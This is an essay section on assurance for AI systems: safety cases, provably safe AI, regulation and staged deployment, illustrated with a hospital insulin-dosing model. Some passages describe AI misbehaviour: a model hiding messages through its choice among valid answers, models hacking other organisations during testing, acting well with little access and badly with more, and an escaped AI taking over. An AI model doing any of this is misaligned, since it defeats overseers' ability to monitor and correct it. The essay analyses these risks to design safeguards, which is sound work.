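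None of these documents proves anything about a model's goals. Researchers measure what models do in tests and in monitored use, then judge what the results imply about situations they have not observed. That can support the conclusion that a risk is "very low", but it can't show that the risk of extinction is within the limit Stuart Russell proposed, at most one in 100 million per year. If an argument that the risk is within that limit had even a 1% chance of being flawed, someone would also have to show that the yearly risk would be below one in a million if the argument were flawed.

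### Arguing for what one hopes is true

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air pipe. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft, meant to find this kind of danger, less than two years earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the most important dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and had not made this clear to the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had not checked the work properly. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years, and treated the safety case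 as paperwork.

One disaster can't show how often safety cases fail, and an honest search might have found the danger within the same format. But Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the format encourages the mistake, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would have them look for ways it could be unsafe. AI developers are at least as exposed to this bias, since they write the safety cases for their own products and lose money if they delay a release.

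Bloomfield and Rushby also worry about confirmation bias, and suggest that a separate team write a "countercase" arguing that the main claim is false. That team's task is easier because one strong objection is enough. Ord and colleagues propose a similar approach to estimating catastrophic risk, in which two teams take turns criticising each other's work. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) sorts known examples into seven categories, which reviewers can use to search for defeaters more systematically. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and make them shorter and easier to understand.

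A newer danger is that an AI system can now write a polished safety case that nobody has thought through. Barrett and colleagues would require the decision-maker to show that they understand the case, for example by defending it without AI help or by finding the error in a plausible argument. They have designed such tests but not yet given them to anyone. While preparing to be tested, the team members found gaps in their own understanding of a case they had helped to write.

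The hospital asks two nurses and an engineer who had no part in its safety case to argue that the system is unsafe. They challenge the claim that nothing else can cause a badly wrong dose. When the checks reject a recommendation, a nurse works out the dose by hand, and nurses get one dose in 1,000 badly wrong. If the checks reject one dose in 20, these calculations add one bad dose in 20,000, half of what the hospital allows. Common faults may add another one in 100,000. To stay within the limit, the model would then have to fail less than once in 25,000 doses, and the test supports that with only 57% confidence.

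The hospital then has a second nurse check every dose worked out by hand, which cuts the error rate for those doses to one in 10,000. Its confidence that errors from all sources together stay within the limit rises to 91%. This is still below the 95% it claimed for the model alone, and the hospital records the difference as a residual doubt.

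## Whether advanced AI should need a guarantee before deployment

Based on its safety case, the hospital is 91% confident that patients will get at most one badly wrong dose in 10,000. That may be good enough for a system that replaces nurses who make ten times as many mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems that could do catastrophic damage need stronger assurance. They would require developers to provide a quantitative guarantee for systems above some threshold of risk or capability.

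### What counts as guaranteed safe

A guaranteed safe system, in their definition, comes with a guarantee made from a world model, a specification and a verifier. These have to meet three conditions:

- The specification expresses how much risk society is willing to accept.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.
- The world model covers every future effect of the system and its surroundings that matters to the specification, and errs on the side of caution where it can.

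A more formal version of the definition shows how much uncertainty it allows. Let $S$ be the possible states of the world, $A$ the actions the system can take and $O$ the things it can observe. A world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

Here $\Delta(O \times S)$ is the set of all probability distributions over the next observation and the next state, and $\mathcal{P}$ means the model returns a set of these distributions rather than a single one. Someone who has no idea how likely a patient is to skip lunch can therefore include every possible probability. The specification assigns a number $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1 to the system's policy $\pi$, its rule for choosing actions. The verifier works out a set of values this number could have, and the system qualifies if the whole set is acceptable.

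Suppose $\psi$ is the probability, in the worst case the model allows, that a patient gets through the day without blood sugar falling below 4, and the hospital requires $\psi$ to be at least 0.999 (the hospital's numbers are again illustrative). If the verifier can show only that $\psi$ is between 0.95 and 1, the system fails, even if the true value is 1. If the verifier runs longer and narrows the range to between 0.9995 and 1, the system passes. A proof that blood sugar never falls below 4 narrows the range to the single value 1. The definition therefore accepts bounds on a probability, and estimates that converge on such a bound, as well as proofs.

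Dalrymple and colleagues also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A learned black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
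| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Logic in which neural networks supply some human concepts | Automated search for failures from the outside |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | Automated search that also uses the system's internals |
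| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures are likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what is still unchecked at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, short enough for people to read and check |

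In "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. An estimate that converges only in the long run, at level 6 or 7, gives less assurance because nobody knows how far it still is from the value it will converge to.

The components can be at different levels. The proof that the ceiling program never requests more than 10 units doesn't require a world model, because it holds for any patient. To prove anything about the patient's blood sugar, the hospital would need a model of the patient.

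### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro make the stronger claim, in their paper's subtitle, that provable safety is "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). They imagine terrorists who use such an AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make its DNA and release it from drones. If every machine involved required a proof of safety, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, the attack could fail at any stage.

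In "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI", Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro start from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every mathematical structure that fits the axioms. Because computers have a finite number of states, they reason that if no proof exists that a computer is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe. A sufficiently capable AI may find that way, and will use it if the AI is malicious.

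Tegmark and Omohundro are right about a finite machine, but the lack of a known proof does not show that there is a flaw, because a proof may exist and be too long for anyone to find. A flaw may also exist and be too hard for anyone to find. If a computer unlocks for one 128-bit key, an intruder could get in by guessing it, but at a trillion guesses a second this would take about 5 billion billion years on average. Cryptography depends on flaws like this being too hard to find, and Tegmark and Omohundro's own plan depends on cryptography.

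Omohundro has since made the more cautious claim that a complex system nobody has proved safe is very likely to be unsafe. Experience with verified software supports this, since proving seL4 correct exposed many faults that testing had missed.

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote that mathematical proofs improve safety but don't guarantee it. His example was an encryption system for which Michael Rabin had proved in 1979 that reading a message without the key is as hard as factoring a large number. The proof is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the system is secure. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and an attacker who can trick the owner into decrypting a few specially chosen messages can work out the factors and then read any message.

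### The argument, premise by premise

The case for requiring a guarantee does not need Gödel's theorem. It can rest on four premises:

1. Tests cover only a sample of the things a system might do.
2. Capable adversaries search for the cases that the testers missed. The adversary may be a person, another AI or the system itself.
3. Some of those cases would do so much harm that even a small chance of them is unacceptable.
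4. People can model the relevant part of the world well enough to check all the cases.

If all four are true, developers can and should provide a guarantee that covers every modelled case before they deploy the system.

Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The world can also change in response to the system. If people get used to driverless cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the cars' early safety record no longer applies.

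The second premise looks stronger now than when it was written. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, lists disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations during testing. Taylor, who runs an AI company and set up the US government's centre for AI standards, concludes that governments need public, standardised testing tools with formal checks built in. So one can accept the premise and still ask for much less than a guarantee.

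The third premise is false for the dosing model, whose worst mistakes kill one patient at a time, but plausible for a system that could help someone start a pandemic.

Most critics accept these three premises for the most dangerous systems. Andrew Dickson, who has made the most detailed case against the proposal, denies the fourth. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because a guarantee about a model is only as reliable as the model, so people with a guarantee still don't know whether the system is safe. A reliabilist such as Juan Durán could accept the whole argument for systems under attack and still rely on test results for a system in a hospital ward, where nobody is searching for an input that would make it fail.

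### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

Dickson's main point is that proofs about symbols don't cover the physical world, where the harm happens. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proofs covered only the program, not the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. If verification had removed every software fault, the failure rate would have dropped from 50% to about 40%.

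The threats that worry people most involve human bodies and minds, which are much harder to model than a spacecraft. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell of 2 billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complicated. Even a perfect simulator would need data on the body's starting state. A map of about a millionth of one human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain would take about a million times as much.

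Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave three replies. First, the world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, every other way of making AI safe also depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people inspect them. Third, an AI system can carry out a complicated plan to harm humanity only if it can predict the world well, so if such systems are possible, good enough world models must be possible too.

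The last reply is the weakest. An attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while the people writing the guarantee have to cover every plan that might work.

The reply about hidden assumptions is better, and it is also the best answer to Hatfield-Dodds, who says of the framework that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, would prefer researchers to list specific threats and ask why each would or wouldn't cause harm. But moving a problem is worthwhile if the new problem is easier to solve. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well may have millions of parameters that nobody understands, so it is much easier to check that a move follows the rules than to check the program. A hospital might likewise find it easier to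 check a model of how insulin lowers blood sugar than to check the network that recommends the doses. For a system that can talk to anyone about anything, the world model would probably be harder to check than the system, and in that case Hatfield-Dodds's objection holds.

A developer can also shorten the time over which the model must stay accurate. With a one in 1,000 chance of error at each step, cutting a plan from 100 steps to 10 raises the guaranteed probability of safety from about 90% to 99%. But approving ten of these shorter plans in a row lowers the overall probability to about 90% again, unless people use the time between approvals to find and fix mistakes in the model.

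### Models that are right without being exact

Nora Ammann, who co-authored the framework and now directs ARIA's programme on it, argues that critics such as Dickson ask for the wrong kind of accuracy. In her view, a world model must give a range of outcomes that is sure to include the actual one, but it need not predict which one that will be. Verification researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation.

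The hospital's earlier check on doses shows the difference. It assumed that each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by exactly 3 millimoles per litre, so it allowed up to 3.6 units for a patient whose blood sugar was 16, a dose that is dangerous for someone who has been exercising.

Suppose the hospital assumes instead that each unit lowers blood sugar by somewhere between 2 and 4, and does not try to say where. For the same patient, after a dose of $d$ units,

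$$16 - 4d \;\le\; \text{blood sugar} \;\le\; 16 - 2d$$

The lower end stays at 5 or above only if $d$ is at most 2.75, so the pump may deliver 2.7 units. The patient's blood sugar will then end up between 5.2 and 10.6. The hospital cannot predict the exact level, but it has proved that the dose is safe for every patient in the range, including the one who has been exercising. A typical patient, whose blood sugar falls by 3 per unit, ends up at 7.9, close to the target of 7.

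Allowing for a wider range of patient responses quickly makes the treatment less effective. If the hospital widened the range to between 1 and 8, the pump could deliver only 1.3 units, and the typical patient would be left at 12.1. With an upper limit of 20, the dose would be half a unit, which is too little to treat the patient properly. The proof would be valid in each case, but if the range is too narrow, the guarantee is false. For example, a patient whose blood sugar falls by 5 per unit would end up at 2.5 after 2.7 units.

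So someone still has to measure where the range ends. If the hospital checked the records of 30,000 patients and found none outside the range of 2 to 4, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one patient in 10,000 is outside it. The guarantee would be no stronger than that figure. But the hospital would have to measure only one property of patients, and because that property does not depend on the AI system, it could keep the result when the vendor updates the model.

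### People as part of the model

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could make a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest listing what people might do, without estimating how likely each action is, and requiring the system to be safe in every case. This works well when safety does not depend on what people choose. For example, a drug pump can enforce a dose limit however often a patient presses the button.

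A guarantee that must hold whatever people might do works badly for a system that talks to them. Suppose a chatbot says "good morning". If the model allows people to do anything, they might next take a fatal overdose, so no reply would pass the check, and neither would silence. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis from May 2026, mentions specifications that avoid this problem by limiting how much the system can increase the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. "Good morning" would presumably pass. But applying that rule to a more persuasive message requires knowing how much the message changes what its readers do, and the list of possibilities was meant to avoid the need for that kind of psychology. A manipulative system would also look for exceptions to any assumption about what people would never do after reading a text.

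One of Ammann's two responses is to reduce how much the system can communicate. Even a harmless-looking answer can carry a hidden message if the system has a choice of answers. If eight doses would all pass the hospital's check, the model's choice among them carries 3 bits of information. At 200 doses a day, that is 600 bits, enough for about 75 characters of text. If the system also has to prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can communicate at most one bit, by giving the answer or declining to. This makes good sense for a question such as "what is the cheapest schedule for these power stations?", where people can make the answer unique by adding a rule for ties, but it is no use for a conversation.

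The other answer, from Ammann, is that the framework is meant for using powerful AI in fields that scientists already understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It was never meant for chatbots, because Ammann considers natural language too open-ended for a formal specification. Many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses.

This plan is reasonable, but it weakens the argument for requiring a guarantee from advanced AI in general. Critics complain that advocates use closed, well-understood fields to argue that guarantees are feasible, but the most powerful general systems to argue that they are necessary. The complaint seems fair, because the premises about adversaries and extreme losses are most convincing for general systems, while the premise about modelling the world is most convincing for narrow ones.

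### DNA synthesisers and lists of permitted sequences

Laboratories can already order DNA by typing in a sequence, and a dangerous sequence could start a pandemic. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesisers to run only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds replies that proving a sequence safe for people would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

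Omohundro says this misreads the proposal. A board of biologists would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and engineers would prove only that the machine cannot make any others, so nobody would have to define harm mathematically. The machine would compare each order with the list letter by letter, and this check is about as easy to verify as the hospital's ceiling program.

The people who write the list now have to make the biological judgments, and they can make mistakes too. Two permitted pieces might be dangerous when joined. The list also blocks almost every new sequence a researcher might invent, because there are about $10^{120}$ possible sequences of 200 letters and a list might contain only a million of them. A list of forbidden sequences would block fewer new ones, but an adversary could look for a dangerous sequence that isn't on it.

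Ammann suggests a rule that needs no list. A virus has to get into human cells, so a checker could compare each protein a sequence codes for with the proteins on the surface of those cells, and reject the sequence unless it can show that none of the coded proteins helps a virus get in. This is an over-approximation, so it would also block some useful gene therapies. The rule covers only one kind of harm, since a toxin gene can be dangerous without helping any virus. Ammann acknowledges that the full scheme is beyond current abilities.

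Dickson also argues that a bound on the probability of failure is little use here unless it is very low. If a machine let through even 1% of dangerous orders, someone could keep trying variations until one got through. Another problem Dickson raises is that the buyer of a synthesiser can't see whether the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys, but somebody would have to inspect the sensors, and Dickson expects that such proofs would always need intensive physical inspections as well.

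Even so, the permitted list is a good example of a worthwhile guarantee that people could get soon. It works because a DNA synthesiser does one thing, and people can tolerate it rejecting most requests.

### What has happened since 2024

The largest attempt to build the framework is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme in Britain, which has a budget of £59 million. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper, a component that checks each proposed action against a specification and blocks those that fail.

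The programme changed course in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled a competition to choose a team to train specialised AI for writing world models and proofs, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, who was running the programme, had told ARIA that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have these abilities anyway, and that the competition would most likely end without a winner.

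Ammann says the £18 million set aside for that work now pays for open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check formal models. According to the thesis, timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely", so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with computer security. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In an earlier US military research programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter.

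The change of course supports both sides. Advocates predicted that AI would soon make proofs cheap, and it has. Smith (2026) writes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that formal verification was too expensive for almost everyone until Anthropic's work on 123 software libraries. But those proofs are about programs, and Dickson, who had always expected AI to help with proofs, doubted that it would help as much with modelling the physical world. Nobody has yet shown a guarantee of the kind that Dickson said was out of reach.

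Other organisations have also focused on the computers that run AI. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure this infrastructure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* recommends formal methods for small, critical parts of data centres that protect AI models from theft, along with one-way data links. RAND thinks such centres could be built now, but their fixed software and limited connections would suit national security better than ordinary business. Some still hope to constrain AI itself. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) says that formal methods could provide "guaranteed boundaries" on AI systems in critical infrastructure.

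Whether secure infrastructure counts as AI safety depends partly on how the term is defined. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but says that it is no substitute for AI safety work. The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* accepts that people would want a secure power grid anyway, but argues that the threat of superintelligent AI could justify far more protection than the threat of ordinary hackers does, because the added protection might make it harder for an AI system that had escaped its developers to take over. This benefit does not depend on a model of human psychology, but it falls far short of a guarantee that the AI system is safe to deploy.

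### What a requirement would do

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal to the rules for medicines, which require a company to show the US Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe before selling it. The comparison supports putting the burden on the company but not asking for a proof, because the evidence for a new drug comes mostly from clinical trials, which are statistical. Dalrymple and colleagues mention bridges, a quarter of which collapsed within a decade in the 1870s. Better theory later cut that figure to less than 0.4%. This is a good argument for understanding a system as well as testing it, but engineers made bridges safer with models, measurements and generous margins for error, and nobody guarantees that a bridge will stand.

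No developer of a general-purpose chatbot could provide a guarantee today, so a government requirement for one would amount to a ban. A ban might be right for some systems, but the argument from the four premises can't show that, because its fourth premise is false for those systems. Supporters of a ban would have to argue that the expected harm of deploying a system outweighs the expected benefit, and they would need to estimate the same probabilities they had hoped to avoid by requiring a guarantee.

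A ban would also work only if companies and countries everywhere followed it. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified software can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. If that is right, those that ignored the ban would have an advantage. Restricting AI to answering questions would not help for long, since anyone can ask it for the best next action, carry that out and ask again. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is hardware that runs only programs with a proof, but this needs the kind of international agreement that ARIA's programme no longer relies on.

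Guarantees could make agreements between rivals easier to keep. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that rivals who don't trust each other can each check the same proof, much as countries that sign nuclear treaties inspect each other's facilities. A published specification also gives the public something definite to debate. But a single guarantee issued before deployment would not be enough for a system that attackers keep probing. NIST concluded from its theorem about guardrails that operators must keep monitoring and updating them.

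Regulators could avoid most of these objections by demanding a guarantee only for particular dangerous actions, such as making DNA or changing a power station's settings, wherever people can write down what is allowed and a machine can refuse everything else. For the rest of an advanced system's behavior, they would have to decide how much evidence of other kinds is enough, or keep the system out of use.

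The hospital takes this approach with the language model that was going to answer questions from patients at home. Three nurses and a diabetes specialist write 40 replies that would be safe for any patient, and the model only chooses among them. A short verified program makes sure that patients see nothing else. One reply tells patients to measure their blood sugar and, if it is below 4, to take sugar and no insulin. The model will sometimes choose a reply that doesn't answer the question, so every reply ends with the ward's telephone number.

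## Deciding to deploy and when to withdraw reliance

The hospital is 91% confident that its dosing system will stay within the limit of one badly wrong dose in 10,000 (these numbers are again illustrative). Its managers must now decide whether to switch the system on, how many patients to start with, and what would make them switch it off.

### What the rules require

Most of the main rules for releasing advanced AI require developers to write down how they manage risk and then do what they wrote. None of the rules requires a proof, and hardly any require a numerical measure of reliability.

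California's SB 53 is typical. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the largest models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks if their yearly revenue exceeds \$500 million. These are risks of certain incidents, such as an AI-run cyberattack, that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than \$1 billion of damage. These developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They choose their own thresholds for treating a model as dangerous. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". An earlier version in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

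The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to \$1 million for a first violation. Legislators dropped outside audits from this law too, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

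In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company could comply with SB 53 by announcing that it does essentially nothing about these risks. The group also points out that a company can drop a commitment by publishing the change. Fining companies for breaking their frameworks may even encourage them to write vague ones, with fewer commitments to break.

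The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to publish a framework from 2028 and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to measure how often the model fails, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could still pass.

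In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Standards on internal controls are not due until January, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

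The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a number. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to test them against "probabilistic thresholds" that are set in advance and suit the intended purpose, but developers choose the thresholds. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires evaluations and risk management. Developers who sign the EU's 2025 code of practice also promise to define how much risk they will accept and, with some exceptions, to let independent experts evaluate their models.

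Companies' policies resemble the American laws. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The 2025 frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind list dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. They call for stronger safeguards once a model has those capabilities, but they don't set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

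Western aviation regulators accept evidence that programmers followed demanding practices. They do not ask manufacturers to show statistically that software faults will stay within aviation's strict numerical limits. Evidence about programming practices works less well for machine learning, where nobody writes the rules by hand. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance therefore proposes "learning assurance", in which developers would define the conditions of use, show that the training data cover them, and bound how much worse the model could do on new data. British nuclear regulators ask for both evidence of good development practice and independent checks that include statistical testing.

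| Rules | Numerical reliability | Documented process | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Yes | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, from 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, but developers set it | Yes | For some products |
| EU code of practice | Developers define acceptable risk | Yes | Evaluation of the model, with exceptions |
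| White House accord | None announced | Yes, voluntary | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| Three leading developers' frameworks | No | Yes | Varies |
| European aviation guidance on machine learning | Limits for the aircraft, and a bound for the model | Yes | The regulator reviews the design |

A developer can therefore satisfy most of these rules without anyone having established how reliable its system is.

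### Starting with few uses

Even when nobody knows the failure rate, people can limit the damage by limiting the number of uses. If the dosing model turned out to get one dose in 100 badly wrong, a trial of 100 doses would produce one bad dose on average. If 1,000 hospitals adopted it at once and each used it for 200 doses a day, it would produce an average of 2,000 bad doses a day.

A trial also helps to correct mistakes in the safety case. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly advance assessments can go wrong. In a talk, Strigini (2025) considered a system with a 90% chance of having a failure rate of one in 10 million missions and a 10% chance of having a rate of one in 100. The overall risk is about one in 1,000 per mission, nearly all of it from the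 worse possibility. After 1,000 missions without a failure, the risk falls to about one in 7 million, because a system that bad would almost certainly have failed by then. But if the worse possibility were one failure in 10,000 missions, those 1,000 missions would reduce the risk by only about a tenth.

How fast can use grow if nobody knows how bad the worse possibility is? Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked this out for driverless vehicles. Suppose a system has no dangerous design fault with probability $P$, and otherwise fails at some unknown rate. Let $x$ be the probability that a faulty system would have got through all its uses so far. It would then get through $k$ times as many further uses with probability $x^k$. Given a clean record, the probability that the next stage is clean too is

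$$\frac{P + (1-P)\,x^{1+k}}{P + (1-P)\,x}$$

Because $x$ is unknown, the calculation uses the value that gives the lowest probability of getting through the next stage. That value corresponds to a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to show up soon. With $P$ at 0.9 and $k$ at 3, the worst $x$ is about 0.62 and the probability is 95%. Someone who is 90% sure that a system has no dangerous fault can therefore be 95% sure of getting through a stage three times as long as its whole clean record.

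This method suits failures that should never happen. The dosing model will sometimes choose a bad dose, but the verified program and the pump should never deliver more than 10 units at once. After checking the pump, cartridges and network, the hospital is 90% sure that no design fault could cause an overdose that large. The hospital plans three stages.

| Stage | Doses | Duration | Badly wrong doses expected if the system is exactly at its limit |
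|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One ward, with a nurse watching every dose and ready to stop the pump | 6,000 | 30 days | 0.6 |
| 2. The same ward, without the nurse watching | 18,000 | 90 days | 1.8 |
| 3. Four wards with similar patients | 72,000 | 90 days | 7.2 |

Nurses working out the doses themselves would make ten times as many serious mistakes. In stage 1, a severe overdose counts as a failure even if the nurse stops it in time. Stages 2 and 3 are each three times as long as everything before them, so each has at most a 5% chance of a severe overdose. The hospital will stop at the first severe overdose, so the expected number is at most 0.05 per stage. The hospital is 90% sure that there is no fault that would cause one, so the total risk from such a fault is at most 10%, however many stages follow.

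The method depends heavily on the confidence people start with. If they start only 50% sure, they can be 95% sure of getting through the next stage only if it is at most a fifth as long as the clean record. To be 95% sure of getting through a stage 100 times as long as the record, they have to start 95% sure, so the record adds almost nothing.

A growing fleet also uses up its safety margin faster. If a vendor adds hospitals at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time. A clean record over a time $t$ then supports a further time of

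$$\left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t$$

With $k$ at 3, a clean year supports one more year, compared with three more if the number of hospitals stays the same.

Aircraft arguably enter service in stages already. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that a new type may make only about 1,000 test flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights. Test flights can't justify confidence in that many flights, but they can help to justify the first six months of service with a few aircraft. Those six months then help to justify the next six.

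### When one failure is too many

Staged deployment reveals a fault by letting it cause a failure. A hospital can recover from such a failure if a nurse is standing by when a pump goes wrong, but staged deployment can't teach us about a failure that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

Suppose a severe failure would be so bad that each stage may have at most a one-in-a-million chance of it. Someone who was 90% sure before the first use that the system had no fault that could cause such a failure, and has since seen 100,000 uses without one, could justify only two more uses. To justify another 100,000, they would have needed to start out about 99.9996% sure. Nearly all of that confidence would have to come from something other than the record of use, such as a proof, an understanding of the system, or limits on what it can do.

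A single failure also invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, but it becomes a problem later for any system that is acceptable but imperfect. A driverless car that meets a target of one serious accident in 100 million kilometres still has about a 10% chance of having one in its first 10 million. After such an accident, the method can't be used to distinguish a car that meets the target from one that doesn't.

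The calculation also assumes that future uses resemble past ones. An AI system could pass every early stage while it has little access, then behave badly once it has more. To guard against this, developers would do better to increase the system's access in stages, along with its number of uses, and to ensure that people can undo its actions at each stage. Even then, good behavior at one level of access is weak evidence of good behavior at the next.

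### What should end reliance

Before deployment, the hospital decides what will make it withdraw the system, because by the time something goes wrong, staff may depend on it and managers may have praised it in public.

When a new version of the model comes out, the hospital can no longer rely on the old test results. It turns off automatic updates and runs each new version on its stored records before using it. If the vendor could show that an update made nothing worse, the old test results would still count, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows how to allow for doubt about such a claim. That doubt limits how much old results can help. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a driverless vehicle moves to a new area that is probably no more dangerous than the old one. After 200 clean scenarios in the new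 area, confidence in the vehicle's safety is 84%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises it only to about 90%.

Changes in the patients matter as much, such as when children came to the adult ward. Staff would notice a new group of patients within days but might take months to notice a moderate rise in bad doses. The hospital therefore compares each week's patients with the test records, and returns to manual dosing for any group whose share of patients has grown well above its share of the test records.

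If an assumption of the proof fails, the hospital should stop using the system immediately, even if no patient has been harmed. For example, if the purchasing department ordered pumps that count in whole units, the first dose could be ten times too large, so no statistical test would warn the hospital in time. The hospital makes a named person responsible for each assumption, and nobody may change the pumps, the insulin or the network without that person's agreement.

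The hospital also stops relying on the system at once if it causes a severe overdose. It doesn't stop after one ordinary bad dose, because it expects about seven of those a year even if the system meets its limit.

### A stopping rule for ordinary failures

If the hospital repeated a standard statistical test every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would eventually get a false alarm even from a good system. A sequential test avoids this. The one below is a version of a method the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

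The hospital keeps a score to compare two possible failure rates for the model, one in 1,000, which is the same as the nurses' rate, and the permitted one in 10,000. The score starts at 1. Each badly wrong dose multiplies it by 10, because such a dose is ten times as likely at the higher rate. Every other dose multiplies it by about 0.9991, because it is slightly less likely at the higher rate. If the score reaches 100, the hospital stops using the model.

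If the system is exactly at its limit, each dose multiplies the score on average by

$$0.0001 \times 10 + 0.9999 \times \frac{0.999}{0.9999} = 1$$

If many hospitals used such systems and each froze its score when it stopped testing, their average score would stay at 1. If more than one in 100 of them ever reached a score of 100, those hospitals alone would push the average above 1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the test runs.

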